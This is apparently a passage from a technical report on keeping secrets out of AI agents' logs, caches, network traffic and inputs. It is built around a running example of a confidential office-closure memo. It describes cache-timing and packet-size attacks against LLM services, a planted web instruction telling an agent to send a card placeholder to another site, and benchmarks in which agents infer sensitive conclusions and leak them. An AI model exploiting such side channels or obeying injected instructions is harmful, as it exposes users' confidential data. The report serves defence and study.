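A log can have a much wider audience than the conversation. At LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to different AI models, a fault in early 2026 put credentials into logs. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) lists who might have seen them: administrators with access to spending records, and anyone with access to the system that stored the traces. A person could belong to either group without having permission to read the documents that an agent uses.

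Whoever configures the storage decides how long logs are kept. tianpan.co's *The AI Observability Leak* (2026) describes an unnamed company that kept its logs for 400 days with an outside provider, without a data-processing agreement. The logs contained medical summaries, payment keys and the full text of a confidential acquisition memo that someone had asked an assistant to summarise. According to the post, an engineer had set up the connection during a hackathon. This is one blogger's anecdote, but it is technically unsurprising. An employee without access to the Leeds memo might find it in such a log a year later.

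In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone could query from a browser without a password. They found it through two unusual open ports while examining DeepSeek's public web addresses, which Fortune (2025) reported took them minutes. One table held more than a million log entries dating from January 6, including chat histories and secret keys in plain text. Visitors could also have taken full control of the database. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz got in touch.

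The leak did not involve a jailbreak or a model error. Even if DeepSeek had filtered every answer perfectly, the users' own messages would still have been in the table.

Password protection isn't enough, because a log platform collects secrets from many applications in one place. eSecurity Planet's *Hack the AI Brain* reports that researchers at Miggo Security found a flaw in LangSmith, a popular platform for agent logs. An attacker could have taken over the account of a user who visited a malicious webpage while logged in.

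### Redaction, references and labels

One remedy is to redact restricted content before the software writes it anywhere. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a prototype that masked unneeded fields in messages and memory. Leaks there fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The prototype had a list of all the private fields in each scenario, which few real systems have.

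Without a list of the secrets, a redactor has to recognise them by itself. On AgentLeak's test set, exact matching found 8% of leaks, and adding patterns for structured data raised this to 18%. Adding a language model raised it to 93%, but this requires another model call on everything the system writes.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* proposes a redactor called RECONS, which detects private values and then checks whether the recipient may have them. RECONS preserved 94.1% of permitted disclosures, while masking every detected value preserved 20.5%. The two methods left similar shares of unauthorised disclosures, 29.25% for RECONS and 28.3% for masking every detected value. Detection failures accounted for 95.5% of the unauthorised disclosures that remained.

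Redaction can also fail when some text bypasses a working detector. LangSmith had a setting to hide model outputs in its logs. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41182* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, the setting covered the input and output fields but not the events the software recorded for each streamed token. Anyone who read those events in order could see the complete answer. LangSmith has since fixed this.

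In the LiteLLM incident, credentials were logged because of a safety check. Some customers had written their own filters, which could return the entire request, including the credentials attached to it, along with a verdict. LiteLLM logged what the filter returned. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends continuously measuring how much of a log the redaction covers, which should help catch faults like these.

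Builders can often avoid having to redact messages between agents. In an example from *MNC* (2026), several agents know why their users are unavailable, but the coordinator needs only a time when everyone can meet. The application, not the agent requesting information, decides what each message may contain. Similarly, the booking assistant could send its partner a list of seven offices without mentioning the memo. But the missing office could still reveal the closure, as it could in the list shown to the employee.

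Engineers don't know in advance what they will need from a log, so leaving the content out is harder. OpenTelemetry suggests storing it separately and writing only a reference in the log, especially in live systems that handle sensitive data. The memo's text would sit in a store with its own access rules, and an engineer reading the log would see something like "document 4172". Deleting the text from the store later would make every reference to it useless, and would be much easier than finding copies in old logs.

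If the software replaces all content with references, it doesn't have to recognise which content is secret. But a reference can itself reveal the secret, as a file name such as "Leeds closure plan" does. A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text, can also reveal it. If the text is only the name of the closing office, an engineer can compute the hashes of all eight office names and see which one matches. The separate store also needs better protection than DeepSeek's database had, because the secret can still leak from there.

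The store can use labels to control who may open each entry. As with reasoning traces, only the directors could open a log entry that draws on the memo, even if the entry mentions only a lease on Wellington Street. This doesn't require a detector to classify the entry's text, but the software must carry the labels correctly from the search result to the log.

Because every prompt after the search contains the memo, every later model call and its results get the directors' label too. An engineer repairing the calendar tool could therefore read the log only up to the search, even though the fault may come later. Exempting harmless-looking details such as tool names and token counts would make the log more useful, but those details can also depend on the memo. A company could ask a director to approve access to particular entries, or give a few engineers the necessary clearance.

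This scheme works less well for dangerous knowledge that comes from a model's weights. An agent might write a harmful procedure into a message or a file while its answer stays harmless, and a log can keep a draft that a filter blocked. The software can still store this text separately and use a reference in its place, but the text has no label to copy because it did not come from a labelled document. The builder would have to restrict everything the model writes or use a classifier to decide which entries need protection.

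## Caches, timing and network traffic

A secret can leak without appearing in any text an agent writes. Someone who measures how quickly a reply arrives, or how large its encrypted packets are, can learn about text they can't read. These channels mainly expose run-time secrets, such as the Leeds memo, because they carry traces of what people sent and received. They reveal little about dangerous knowledge in a model's weights.

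### How a cache makes a reply faster

For each token in a prompt, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The model compares later tokens with the keys to work out which earlier tokens matter, then uses those tokens' values. A token's key and value depend only on the text up to that point, so they stay the same as the text grows. The server stores them in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

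Prefix caching reuses this work between requests. If a new prompt opens with the same tokens as an earlier one, the server fetches the stored keys and values for the shared opening and computes only the rest, so the reply starts sooner. The match has to begin at the first token, because changing one word can change the keys and values of everything after it.

Many servers store the cache in blocks of, for example, 16 tokens. They find each block by a hash of its tokens and the previous block's hash:

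h₀ = H(tokens in block 0)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens in block j)

*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) points out that nothing in this calculation identifies the sender. If two customers use the same server, each customer's prompts can speed up replies to the other.

Suppose the company has a standard closure notice of about 2,100 tokens. The first line names the office, and the rest never changes. A director sends the Leeds version to a model for proofreading, and the server caches it. An employee who has the blank template can then try different offices:

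| First line of the employee's prompt | Match with the director's prompt | Wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| "Notice: closure of Leeds office" | The whole notice | About 33 ms |
| "Notice: closure of Bristol office" | Nothing, because the first block differs | About 150 ms |

The notice is invented, but the times are Addagada's measurements for a model with 7 billion parameters and a shared opening of 2,119 tokens. With eight offices, the employee needs at most seven guesses. Each guess can be timed reliably only once, because the employee's prompt then enters the cache and would make a repeat look like a match.

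If the notice named the office in its last line instead, both prompts would match almost completely and the times would barely differ. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the timing gap grows with the length of the shared opening and the size of the model. It shrinks on faster chips, and it almost disappears on a busy server because requests spend most of their time queueing.

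### Testing real providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for shared caches in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent:

1. One account sent a random prompt, up to 25 times, so that the server might cache it.
2. A second account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and the researchers recorded the wait for the first token.
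3. For comparison, they recorded the wait for a completely new random prompt.
4. They collected 250 times of each kind, in random order.

If the provider doesn't share a cache between the two accounts, both sets of times come from the same distribution. Gu and colleagues used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether they did. For every possible waiting time, the test compares the share of replies in each set that had arrived by then, and takes the largest difference. They reported caching only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests, and they used stricter limits when they ran several tests on one service.

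The researchers detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that converts text into numbers for search. For the chat models tested, OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within a customer's organisation, which matched their documentation. The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

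Limiting cache sharing to one organisation would not protect the Leeds memo, because the employee and the directors work for the same company. Gu and colleagues consider this risk slight, since an organisation chooses its members, but they suggest that a company could set up separate organisations for different groups of staff. Even a separate cache for each account may not help if a company assistant sends everyone's requests through one account, because the provider would treat them all as a single user.

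How much an attacker can learn depends on what they already know. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one extra cached token, so they could not extract unknown prompts word by word. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists two laboratory attacks that did better, with success rates of 89% to 99% at roughly 110 to 310 requests per token. Gu and colleagues doubted that one of these attacks, which ran without network delays, threatened real services.

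Checking a guess takes far fewer requests than reconstructing a text. Addagada calculates that an unknown block of 16 tokens has about 10⁸³ possible values, too many to search. An attacker who knows the rest of the prompt can test whether a particular account number is in the cache with a single request. The Leeds closure is similarly easy to check for.

### Who may reuse a cached block

Denning's labels suggest that whether a request hits the cache should depend only on data its sender is allowed to read. Each block would get the join of the labels of everything in the prompt up to that point. Everyone could still reuse the blocks containing the assistant's general instructions, but only the three directors could reuse blocks from the memo onwards.

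Giving each user a separate cache is the simplest way to prevent leaks between users, and Gu and colleagues recommend it. It is stricter than the rule, because the directors can't share cached content with one another and users can't share the cached instructions. Chu and colleagues tested separate caches on one model with 70 billion parameters. The first token took 8.3% to 38.9% longer than with a fully shared cache, depending on how much the users' prompts overlapped.

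Addagada's system, KVGov, isolates users by changing the hash. The server combines a secret with the authenticated user's identity to produce a code σ, and adds it to the first block:

h₀ = H(σ, tokens in block 0)

Each hash feeds into the next, so the whole chain becomes specific to that user. An employee who guesses the notice correctly gets a different hash from the director's, so there is no match. The extra calculation takes about 1.3 millionths of a second. In simulations, the success rate of three known attacks fell from 100% to 0%. Addagada notes that the 100% and 0% rates follow from how the simulation works, so the argument for KVGov depends on it being infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash.

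Adding σ at the first private block, instead of the first block of the prompt, would let users keep sharing the cached instructions. Addagada estimates that this would preserve about 93% of the caching benefit if 2,000 of 2,119 tokens were common to all users, but has not built or measured this design. A builder could also derive σ from the list of permitted readers. The three directors would then share a cache, which is very close to what the label rule allows.

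Other designs use detectors to decide what to share. SafeKV, the system that Chu and colleagues built, marks every new block as private to its creator. Pattern rules, then a small language model, and finally the main model for difficult cases check the text in the background, and the server shares the block only if it passes. A sensitive block leaks if every check that examines it misses the problem:

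P(leak) = α₁ × α₂ × α₃

Here each α is the share of sensitive blocks that a check misses, out of those the previous checks let through. The last check matters most for long prompts, where the small model's accuracy fell to roughly 50%.

SafeKV can also make a shared block private again if users access it in a suspicious pattern, but the paper's descriptions of that pattern conflict. In one passage, it is a sudden spread across many users, and in another, it is many requests from few users.

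In ordinary prefix caching, one private word makes everything after it unshareable. *CachePrune* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead removes individual private tokens and stores the longer stretches between them for reuse wherever the same text appears. Because those stretches were first processed in a different context, the model recomputes about a quarter of their tokens to keep its answers accurate. Scores on two of three tests still fell slightly, for example from 0.30 to 0.28.

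Two other systems respond to how users behave. CacheSolidarity, from Pennas and colleagues, stops sharing an opening once several users reuse it suspiciously. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) keeps the whole cache shared but counts how many different continuations people try after a sensitive opening. When the count passes a limit, the system delays replies so that a match looks like a miss. It delays the whole stream because holding back only the first token would release the next few in a burst that reveals the match.

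| Defence | What users can share | Security | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation per user | Nothing | No matches with other users' prompts | First token up to 38.9% later than with full sharing |
| KVGov, with σ at the first private block | Everything before that block | Same as isolation for the private part, if the builder places the boundary correctly | Estimated 93% of the caching benefit |
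| SafeKV | Blocks that pass the detectors | Attackers could not reliably tell matches from misses in over 94% of attempts | Up to 2.66 times the throughput of isolation |
| CachePrune | Stretches without marked words | No marked word recovered directly; 2.2% guessed exactly from context | First token up to 4.5 times sooner than with no sharing |
| CacheSolidarity | Openings without suspicious reuse | Limits repeated probing | Up to 30% lower latency than isolation |
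| Mirage | Everything, with delays after heavy probing | Three attacks reduced to nearly random guessing | Up to 1.6 times the throughput of isolation |

The speed figures have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The security differences matter more for the memo. Detectors mostly look for personal data such as names and card numbers, so they may miss a memo about an office closure. CachePrune has a strict mode that treats all user input as private, but it still shares passages retrieved from a knowledge base, including the memo.

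Counting guesses works best for long secrets. Yan and Zhang don't claim to hide what the first few attempts reveal, and seven attempts are enough to find the office. Isolation and permission-based hashes protect the memo better because neither depends on detecting a secret or an attack.

Even isolation does not quite satisfy the rule if users share the same memory. Heavy use by the directors could push the employee's entries out of the cache, and the employee could notice that a repeated prompt took longer. The employee would learn only that someone was busy, much as with the slowdown Lampson described.

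### Caches that match by meaning

A semantic cache stores finished answers instead of keys and values. It converts each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. If a new question's embedding q is close enough to a stored one c, the system returns the stored answer without running the model:

(q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖) ≥ threshold

The employee could exploit this without timing any responses. Suppose a director asks "Which office are we closing?" and the system caches the answer. If the employee then asks "Which of our offices is going to shut?", the system could return the director's answer word for word. Dangerous knowledge could leak the same way if a provider lets vetted researchers ask questions that it refuses from others, and both groups share a cache.

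Adding a user's code to a hash doesn't help here, because the system compares meanings and the two questions remain just as similar. Addagada recommends a separate index for each user. Raising the similarity threshold is not a substitute for separate indexes, because the score doesn't reflect who is allowed to read the answer. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026), which studies attackers who plant malicious answers in such caches, also found that valid and invalid matches can have overlapping scores.

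### What encrypted packets reveal

Most chatbots stream an answer token by token. Encryption hides the words from anyone watching the network, such as an internet provider or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi, but it preserves their length:

encrypted size = original size + constant

If an assistant sends each token separately, an observer can work out how many characters the token has. Someone who knew the assistant's usual wording could then tell "Leeds" from "Bristol". According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

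In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the pattern of packet sizes and delays reveals what a conversation is about, even when a provider sends several tokens together. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, repeating each version many times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic and tested them on unseen versions of the question. For 17 models, the best classifier scored over 97%, where 100% means it ranked every money-laundering conversation above all the others.

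The researchers then estimated how well an observer could find conversations on the topic if only one in about 10,000 concerned it. For 17 models, the observer could find a fifth of these conversations without any false alarms. They acknowledge that they extrapolated this from a much smaller test. Real traffic is also more varied.

The researchers notified providers in June 2025. OpenAI responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, in a field called "obfuscation", and Microsoft later did the same. Mistral and xAI also introduced fixes, while some providers declined and others never replied. Microsoft's announcement of the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), says that the company's own fix made the attack "no longer a practical risk".

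On one Microsoft-hosted model, the fix lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft's conclusion is still plausible, because a classifier with a high score can raise many false alarms when the topic is rare. In an earlier test of the same model without the fix, a classifier scored 93.4%. If one conversation in 10,000 had been relevant and the classifier had caught a tenth of those, only about 2% of its alarms would have been correct. But Microsoft's conclusion covers the attacks known at the time. *NetEcho* (2025) examined services that had already added padding and found that their traffic still leaked significant information about both prompts and answers.

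McDonald and Bar Or found that sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested with it, but did little for GPT-4o mini. Inserting fake packets helped somewhat but typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Users can avoid the token-by-token pattern by turning streaming off, although the total length and response time remain visible.

Agents produce more varied traffic than chatbots because they call models repeatedly and pause for tools. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports laboratory experiments in which a classifier identified, with up to 90.7% accuracy, which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was doing. The task was still detectable from one agent's traffic alone. The classifier chose from a known list, which is easier than recognising an unfamiliar task on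 a real network. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) used similar patterns to infer which agent a person was using, which can itself be revealing if the agent gives medical or legal advice.

### Why filters and proofs miss these channels

An output filter reads only the text of an answer. In the cache example, the employee can ask for a one-word reply, and the model may return the same harmless word for Leeds and Bristol. The filter then receives identical text in both cases, while the 117-millisecond difference in timing reveals the secret. It also can't check packet sizes, because the server splits and encrypts the answer after the filter has approved it. A filter can also create a timing leak if it sends suspicious answers to a slower second check, because the delay shows that the first check found something.

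Security proofs for agents usually treat the agent as a program whose visible effects are its messages and tool calls. Response times also depend on the provider's chips, its cache, and how many other customers are waiting. The agent's builder controls none of these, so a proof that covered timing would need an accurate model of the provider's servers and the network. Most proofs therefore assume that observers can't measure time or packet sizes. Claims about cache defences have similar limits. Chu and colleagues, for example, exclude leaks through the number of tokens in an answer.

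In secure multi-execution, the public copy of a program never waits for the secret copy, so its response time should not depend on the memo. But if both copies call a model that uses one shared cache, the secret copy's prompts can speed up the public copy's replies, and the memo can then affect the response time.

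## Keeping restricted data out of the model's input

An assistant that never reads the Leeds memo can't copy it into an answer, a log or a cache. Leaving the memo out of the input is the simplest generation-path constraint, and it covers all these channels without anyone having to list them. However, it only protects secrets that the model would otherwise receive at run time. A model can output dangerous knowledge from its weights without any document in the prompt, so controlling the input can at most stop an agent from looking up more of it.

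### Why the same input gives the same run

Suppose the assistant starts with the same prompt whichever office the memo names.

1. The weights are fixed, so the prompt determines how likely the model is to write each possible reasoning trace and tool call. The same prompt gives the same probabilities.
2. The program runs the tool call. If the tool can't reach the memo, any given call has the same possible results, with the same probabilities, under either memo.
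3. The program adds the result to the prompt. Every possible new prompt is therefore equally likely under both memos, and the argument repeats from the first step until the assistant answers.

Every trace, query and answer then has the same probability whether the memo names Leeds or Bristol. The log and cache entries do too, because the software makes them from the same text. This property is called noninterference, and proving it doesn't require knowing how the model works. The proof doesn't cover data left by other people's runs, such as a director's prompt in a shared cache.

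There is also a version in bits. Let x be everything the agent reads during the run, S the secret, and o whatever an observer sees of the run:

H(S) − H(S|o) ≤ H(S) − H(S|x)

The data processing inequality implies that computing on an input x can't add information about the restricted data S, so the run can leak no more about S than x contains. For example, if the input reveals nothing about which office is closing, the output won't either.

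The argument fails if the secret reaches the agent some other way. If the company trained the model on its internal documents, the weights could contain the memo. A later tool call may also fetch it, for example from a memory that the assistant shares with the directors.

The choice of input can also reveal the secret. Suppose a builder writes a script that reads the memo and deletes any closing office from the list before the assistant sees it. The assistant never reads the memo, but the seven offices it receives exclude Leeds under one memo and Bristol under the other. Its input therefore depends on the secret, and everything it writes may too.

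### Permission checks in the search

The assistant finds the memo because it searches with its own account. A permission-aware search, like Copilot's, uses the employee's identity instead and returns only documents the employee could open directly.

An assistant that posts in a shared channel should check what every member may read, not only the person who asked. If the channel has 20 members, the assistant should search only documents that all 20 may read. This follows from Denning's rule that data may move only to places with the same readers or fewer. Search systems often keep their own copy of each document's reader list, so someone who loses access to a document may still be able to retrieve it until the system refreshes its copy.

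A search system can apply permissions before it looks for matches, or it can find the best matches and then discard the ones the user isn't allowed to read. Both designs keep the text of restricted documents out of the prompt, but discarding matches afterwards can reveal that a restricted document exists and what it is about.

Suppose a search returns the ten best documents that contain every word of the query. The employee searches for "closure" with each of the eight city names, and every search has plenty of permitted matches about roadworks and holidays. Seven of the searches return ten documents, but "Leeds closure" returns nine because the memo was in the top ten and the system discarded it. The system could fill the gap with another document, but fetching it might make that search slightly slower.

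Hidden documents can also affect the order of the permitted ones. Many keyword searches give more weight to rare words, using a formula such as

weight = log₂(N / n)

where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose the company has 1,000 documents, and only one permitted document mentions Wellington Street, where the Leeds office is. The word "Wellington" has a weight of about 10. If the memo also mentions the street and the system counts hidden documents, the weight falls to about 9. That can reorder the results of a query that contains other words as well. An employee would need to know a lot about the documents to interpret the change, so a missing result is easier to exploit.

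| What could depend on the memo | Discarding results after the search | Filtering before the search |
|---|---|---|
| Number of results | Yes, unless the system fills the gap | No |
| Order of results | Yes, if word counts include hidden documents | Yes, if word counts include hidden documents |
| Response time | Yes, if the system has to fetch replacements | No, if the search never touches hidden documents |

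The safest arrangement is a separate index for each group of readers, with word counts based only on that group's documents. This takes more storage, and the company has to update the indexes whenever permissions change.

### Giving the model only what it needs

Permissions limit the assistant to what the employee may know. Data minimisation limits it further, to what the task requires. If the agents in AgentLeak had received only the fields their tasks needed, they would have had no others to leak. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions AirGapAgent, a system that restricts agents to task-relevant data, and AgentDAM, a benchmark that tests how well web agents practise data minimisation.

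A person or program has to decide what the task requires. If a program chooses fields using only their names and the user's request, its choice can't depend on the values in those fields. If it reads the values first, it can make the same mistake as the script that deleted Leeds.

The builder also has to guess, in part, what data a task will need. A room booking obviously needs a date and the number of people, but halfway through, the assistant may also need information on whether anyone uses a wheelchair. A builder can let it request more data during the run, as long as each request goes through the same check.

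Sometimes a task needs a value that the model itself doesn't have to see. If the assistant has to pay for a room with a company card, the program can use a placeholder:

1. The program replaces the card number with "CARD_1" and keeps the real number in a table that the model can't read.
2. The model writes a tool call that pays with CARD_1.
3. The program checks that this tool may receive the card number, then substitutes the number and sends the call.
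4. If the tool's reply repeats the number, the program puts the placeholder back before showing the reply to the model.

The model's input is then the same whatever the card number is. As with references in logs, the placeholder must not be a hash of the value. Without the check in the third step, an attacker could plant an instruction on a web page telling the agent to send CARD_1 to another site, and the program would fill in the number.

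Placeholders suit values that the model only passes along. A model given "CARD_1" can't check whether the card has expired, and one given "OFFICE_3" can't work out whether the office is near a station. The payment tool still receives the real card details, so its logs need protection too. FIDES uses variables to extend placeholders to whole tool results.

### The Copilot failure of early 2026

Besides checking the user's permissions, Microsoft 365 Copilot lets a company restrict its input with a data loss prevention (DLP) policy. The policy can exclude files and emails with a chosen label, such as "Confidential", even when the user has permission to open them. The reason, according to Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations*, is that people can copy or share Copilot's responses in ways that bypass the original document's access controls.

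In January 2026, this second check failed for two email folders, Sent Items and Drafts. Copilot could pick up items in them "even though confidential labels are set in place", according to Microsoft's service notice CW1226324, quoted in *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026). Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue". Other folders appeared to be unaffected.

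Customers first reported the problem on January 21, and Microsoft issued the notice on February 3. According to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, Microsoft identified the fault and began deploying a patch within three hours of logging it. The patch took much longer to reach everyone, and Microsoft was still monitoring the rollout on February 19. In its first alert, Microsoft said only that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages", and the failure got little attention until BleepingComputer reported it two weeks later. TechInformed found that Microsoft did not disclose in its notices when the defect began or how many customers and emails it affected.

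Microsoft told The Stack that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". Users had written the emails themselves and kept them in their own folders. Microsoft also said its access controls remained intact, but conceded that Copilot was meant to exclude protected content.

The reply is credible about access, but it doesn't address the risk that Microsoft's own guidance gives as the reason for such policies. A director could ask Copilot to draft a staff update, receive a paragraph based on a confidential draft about Leeds, and send it to everyone without noticing. The permission check can't prevent this because the director is allowed to read the draft. The label policy was meant to prevent it, but the policy failed and let correctly labelled emails through to Copilot.

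A second check for the same risk helps only if it fails for different reasons. Two checks that each miss 1% of labelled emails will both miss only one email in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but they will fail together if both rely on the same faulty code for Sent Items. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros recommends adding Restricted Content Discovery, which hides whole SharePoint sites from Copilot. It doesn't depend on email labels, but it wouldn't have protected an email in Drafts. Companies could also test whether Copilot excludes labelled emails by putting one about an invented project in each folder and regularly asking Copilot about the project.

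Microsoft 365 for IT Pros ran a test like this after the fix, using an email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents. The policy hid the email's text, but the reply revealed that the email existed. Microsoft confirms that excluded items can still appear in a response's citations, so a revealing file name could expose restricted information if the user shared the response.

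The policy also has gaps when it works as designed. Microsoft says it does not cover calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025, or files that users upload in a prompt. Changes to the policy can take up to four hours to apply, and *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (Redmond, 2026) reports much longer delays with some newer policies. A rule based on labels does not protect a confidential file that nobody labelled. Microsoft plans to add a control for such files in January 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026).

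### Conclusions from permitted fragments

Even if the memo is always kept out of the assistant's input, the assistant may work out what it says from other documents. Suppose the assistant can read a facilities ticket about returning the keys to Wellington Street in June, and a quote for moving 40 desks from Leeds to York. Together they strongly suggest a closure, though neither mentions one.

The noninterference proof still holds. If someone replaced the memo with one naming Bristol and changed nothing else, the assistant would behave the same. But a real decision to close Bristol would have produced a different ticket and a different quote. The input x therefore contains information about the closure even without the memo, and the inequality allows the answer to contain it too.

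Qiao and colleagues tested how often agents reveal conclusions of this kind. In their example, which involves no attack on the system, a user asks an assistant for a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card identifying the guest as a competitor's recruiter, and a search about "non-compete validity". It infers that the user may be looking for another job and includes this in the report, which goes to the user's manager.

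The researchers built 1,000 tasks by working backwards from a sensitive conclusion. They split each conclusion into two to five fragments and placed each fragment in a different tool result, alongside material the task required. No single result was meant to be enough to support the conclusion. The model chose from six tools, received stored results for the ones it chose, and wrote an answer. One language model judged whether the answer completed the task and whether it stated or clearly implied the conclusion, and a second model reviewed the verdicts. People who checked a sample agreed with the verdicts about 90% of the time.

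| Models and settings | Tasks completed | Answers revealing the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Six models, reasoning off | 98.0% | 88.6% |
| Four of the six, reasoning off | 97.8% | 89.4% |
| The same four, reasoning on | 97.9% | 81.4% |
| The same four, reasoning on, told to include only what the task needs | 94.2% | 69.8% |

Across the six models, leaks rose from 78.7% of tasks with two fragments to 93.4% of tasks with five. Reasoning slightly reduced leaks in the answers, but 82.4% of the reasoning traces also revealed the conclusion, including 11% of runs in which the answer did not. With reasoning off, none of the three privacy prompts brought leakage below 86%.

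Training did somewhat better than prompting, but the trained model still revealed too many of the conclusions to be a good safeguard. Qiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on examples of safe answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers. On 500 separate tasks with reasoning off, training reduced leaks from 78.4% to 64.8%, while the best privacy prompt reduced them to 74.0%. Training lowered task completion only slightly, from 98.8% to 97.4%.

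These rates don't measure how often such leaks happen in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every task to make a leak possible. The judge also ignored who would receive the answer. Some of the conclusions are rather dull. For example, the model could reach one about "packet addressing signals" in a network trace by matching a code in one record to its definition in another.

The benchmark shows a limit of choosing whole documents. A model can't skip a tool result that contains a fragment if the task needs something else from the same result. Removing individual fields might help, but the researchers didn't test this. In the expense example, the assistant needs the restaurant charge but hardly needs the user's search history. Leaving the history out would weaken the inference, although lunch with a competitor's recruiter is enough to suggest the same conclusion.

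### Rules about how results may be derived

Data Flow Control, a system from Columbia University, restricts which data can be combined instead of restricting access to each piece. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) describes a financial firm that lets an analyst read advisory data and trading data separately but forbids combining them. The company in the running example could similarly forbid any result that draws on both facilities tickets and removal quotes.

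The rules refer to provenance, which records the input rows behind each row of a result. Multiplication means that the query combined two rows, and addition means that several combinations contributed. If a result has the provenance

t₁·q₁ + t₁·q₂

then the query combined ticket t₁ with quote q₁ and also with quote q₂. A rule can examine the rows in these products, but it can't refer to the order of the calculation, because databases rearrange queries to run them faster.

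One of the published rules lets ordinary users see a result from a table of receipts only if it draws on receipts from at least two people. The software rewrites each query so that the database counts the contributors while it computes the result, then drops any row with fewer than two. On most benchmark queries this added almost no time, whereas recording complete provenance can make a query up to 10,000 times slower.

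The check doesn't need a language model, so it's more dependable than asking a second model to approve each query. In a small test by DAPLab, the Columbia lab that develops the system, two frontier models judged compliance with a tax rule correctly at most half the time. Models can apply easier rules correctly, though. GPT-5.2 made no mistakes when Summers and Wu tested it on permitted status changes.

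Data Flow Control solves the problem of permitted fragments when an agent tries to combine tickets and quotes in one database query. The rule blocks the combination whatever the records contain, so nobody has to recognise a sentence about a closure. But the June 2026 version checks each query separately, so the agent can request the tickets, then the quotes, and both requests pass. Both results are then in the prompt, where the model can combine them without a query.

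The same weakness affects totals. An agent could request the total of ten people's receipts, then the total for nine of those people. Each total covers more than one person, but subtracting the second from the first reveals the tenth person's spending. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, acknowledges that a sequence of queries can violate a policy even if no single query does.

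*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, September 2026) extended the system to agents. The extended version stores prompts, tool calls, tool results and answers as database tables, and checks the rules before each tool call or final answer. When a call fails, the agent receives an explanation and has to write its next attempt as a database query, which makes the source of each value visible. Across four benchmarks, including AgentLeak, attacks succeeded or data leaked 0.2% to 14% of the time, compared with 30% to 74% without the defence.

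This works well when a tool call needs a definite value, such as a product number from the user's own order history. An answer in ordinary prose is harder to trace. For AgentLeak, one rule checks whether the answer contains a patient's social security number and whether the user asked about that patient. This rule is an output filter with access to the records, and it would find nothing to match in a sentence like "Leeds may not be available after June". A rule could ask a language model whether the sentence implies a closure, but the result would be as uncertain as any classifier's. It could instead block every answer once the agent has read both tables, but that would also block many harmless answers. Summers and colleagues leave general rules for flows across several steps to future work.

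Someone also has to know which combinations of data sources are dangerous. Six sources have 57 possible combinations of two or more, and few people would think to connect a key-return ticket with a quote for moving desks. Forbidding all 57 would stop the assistant from comparing the calendar with the list of rooms, which it has to do to book a meeting.

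## Tracking labels through the agent's steps

A database can record which rows produced a result, but a model processes everything in its prompt together. Once an agent has read the Leeds memo, nobody can reliably tell whether the memo shaped the model's next sentence. Taint tracking therefore assumes that whatever the model writes derives from everything it has read, and labels the output accordingly.

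### How FIDES assigns labels

FIDES, the Microsoft agent that Costa and colleagues built in 2025, gives each piece of data a label with two parts. The confidentiality part lists the people who may read the data, as in Denning's lattice. The integrity part is either "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have written the data. It is meant to counter prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from the user.

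When the program combines two pieces of data, it joins the reader lists in the usual way, and the result is untrusted if either piece was. The program keeps these labels itself, so the model can't change them. For the booking assistant, a run without any further protection would go like this:

1. The employee's request enters the conversation as trusted and public, the default for user messages.
2. The assistant searches for office information. The results are a list of offices, which every employee may read, and the memo, which only the three directors may read. Both are trusted.
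3. The program adds the results to the conversation and gives the conversation the join of all the labels, which is trusted and readable only by the directors.
4. The model writes its next tool call. The call and its arguments get the conversation's label, even if the model ignored the memo.
5. The program checks the call against a policy and runs it only if it passes.
6. The tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. Anything the tool writes to storage gets the same label.

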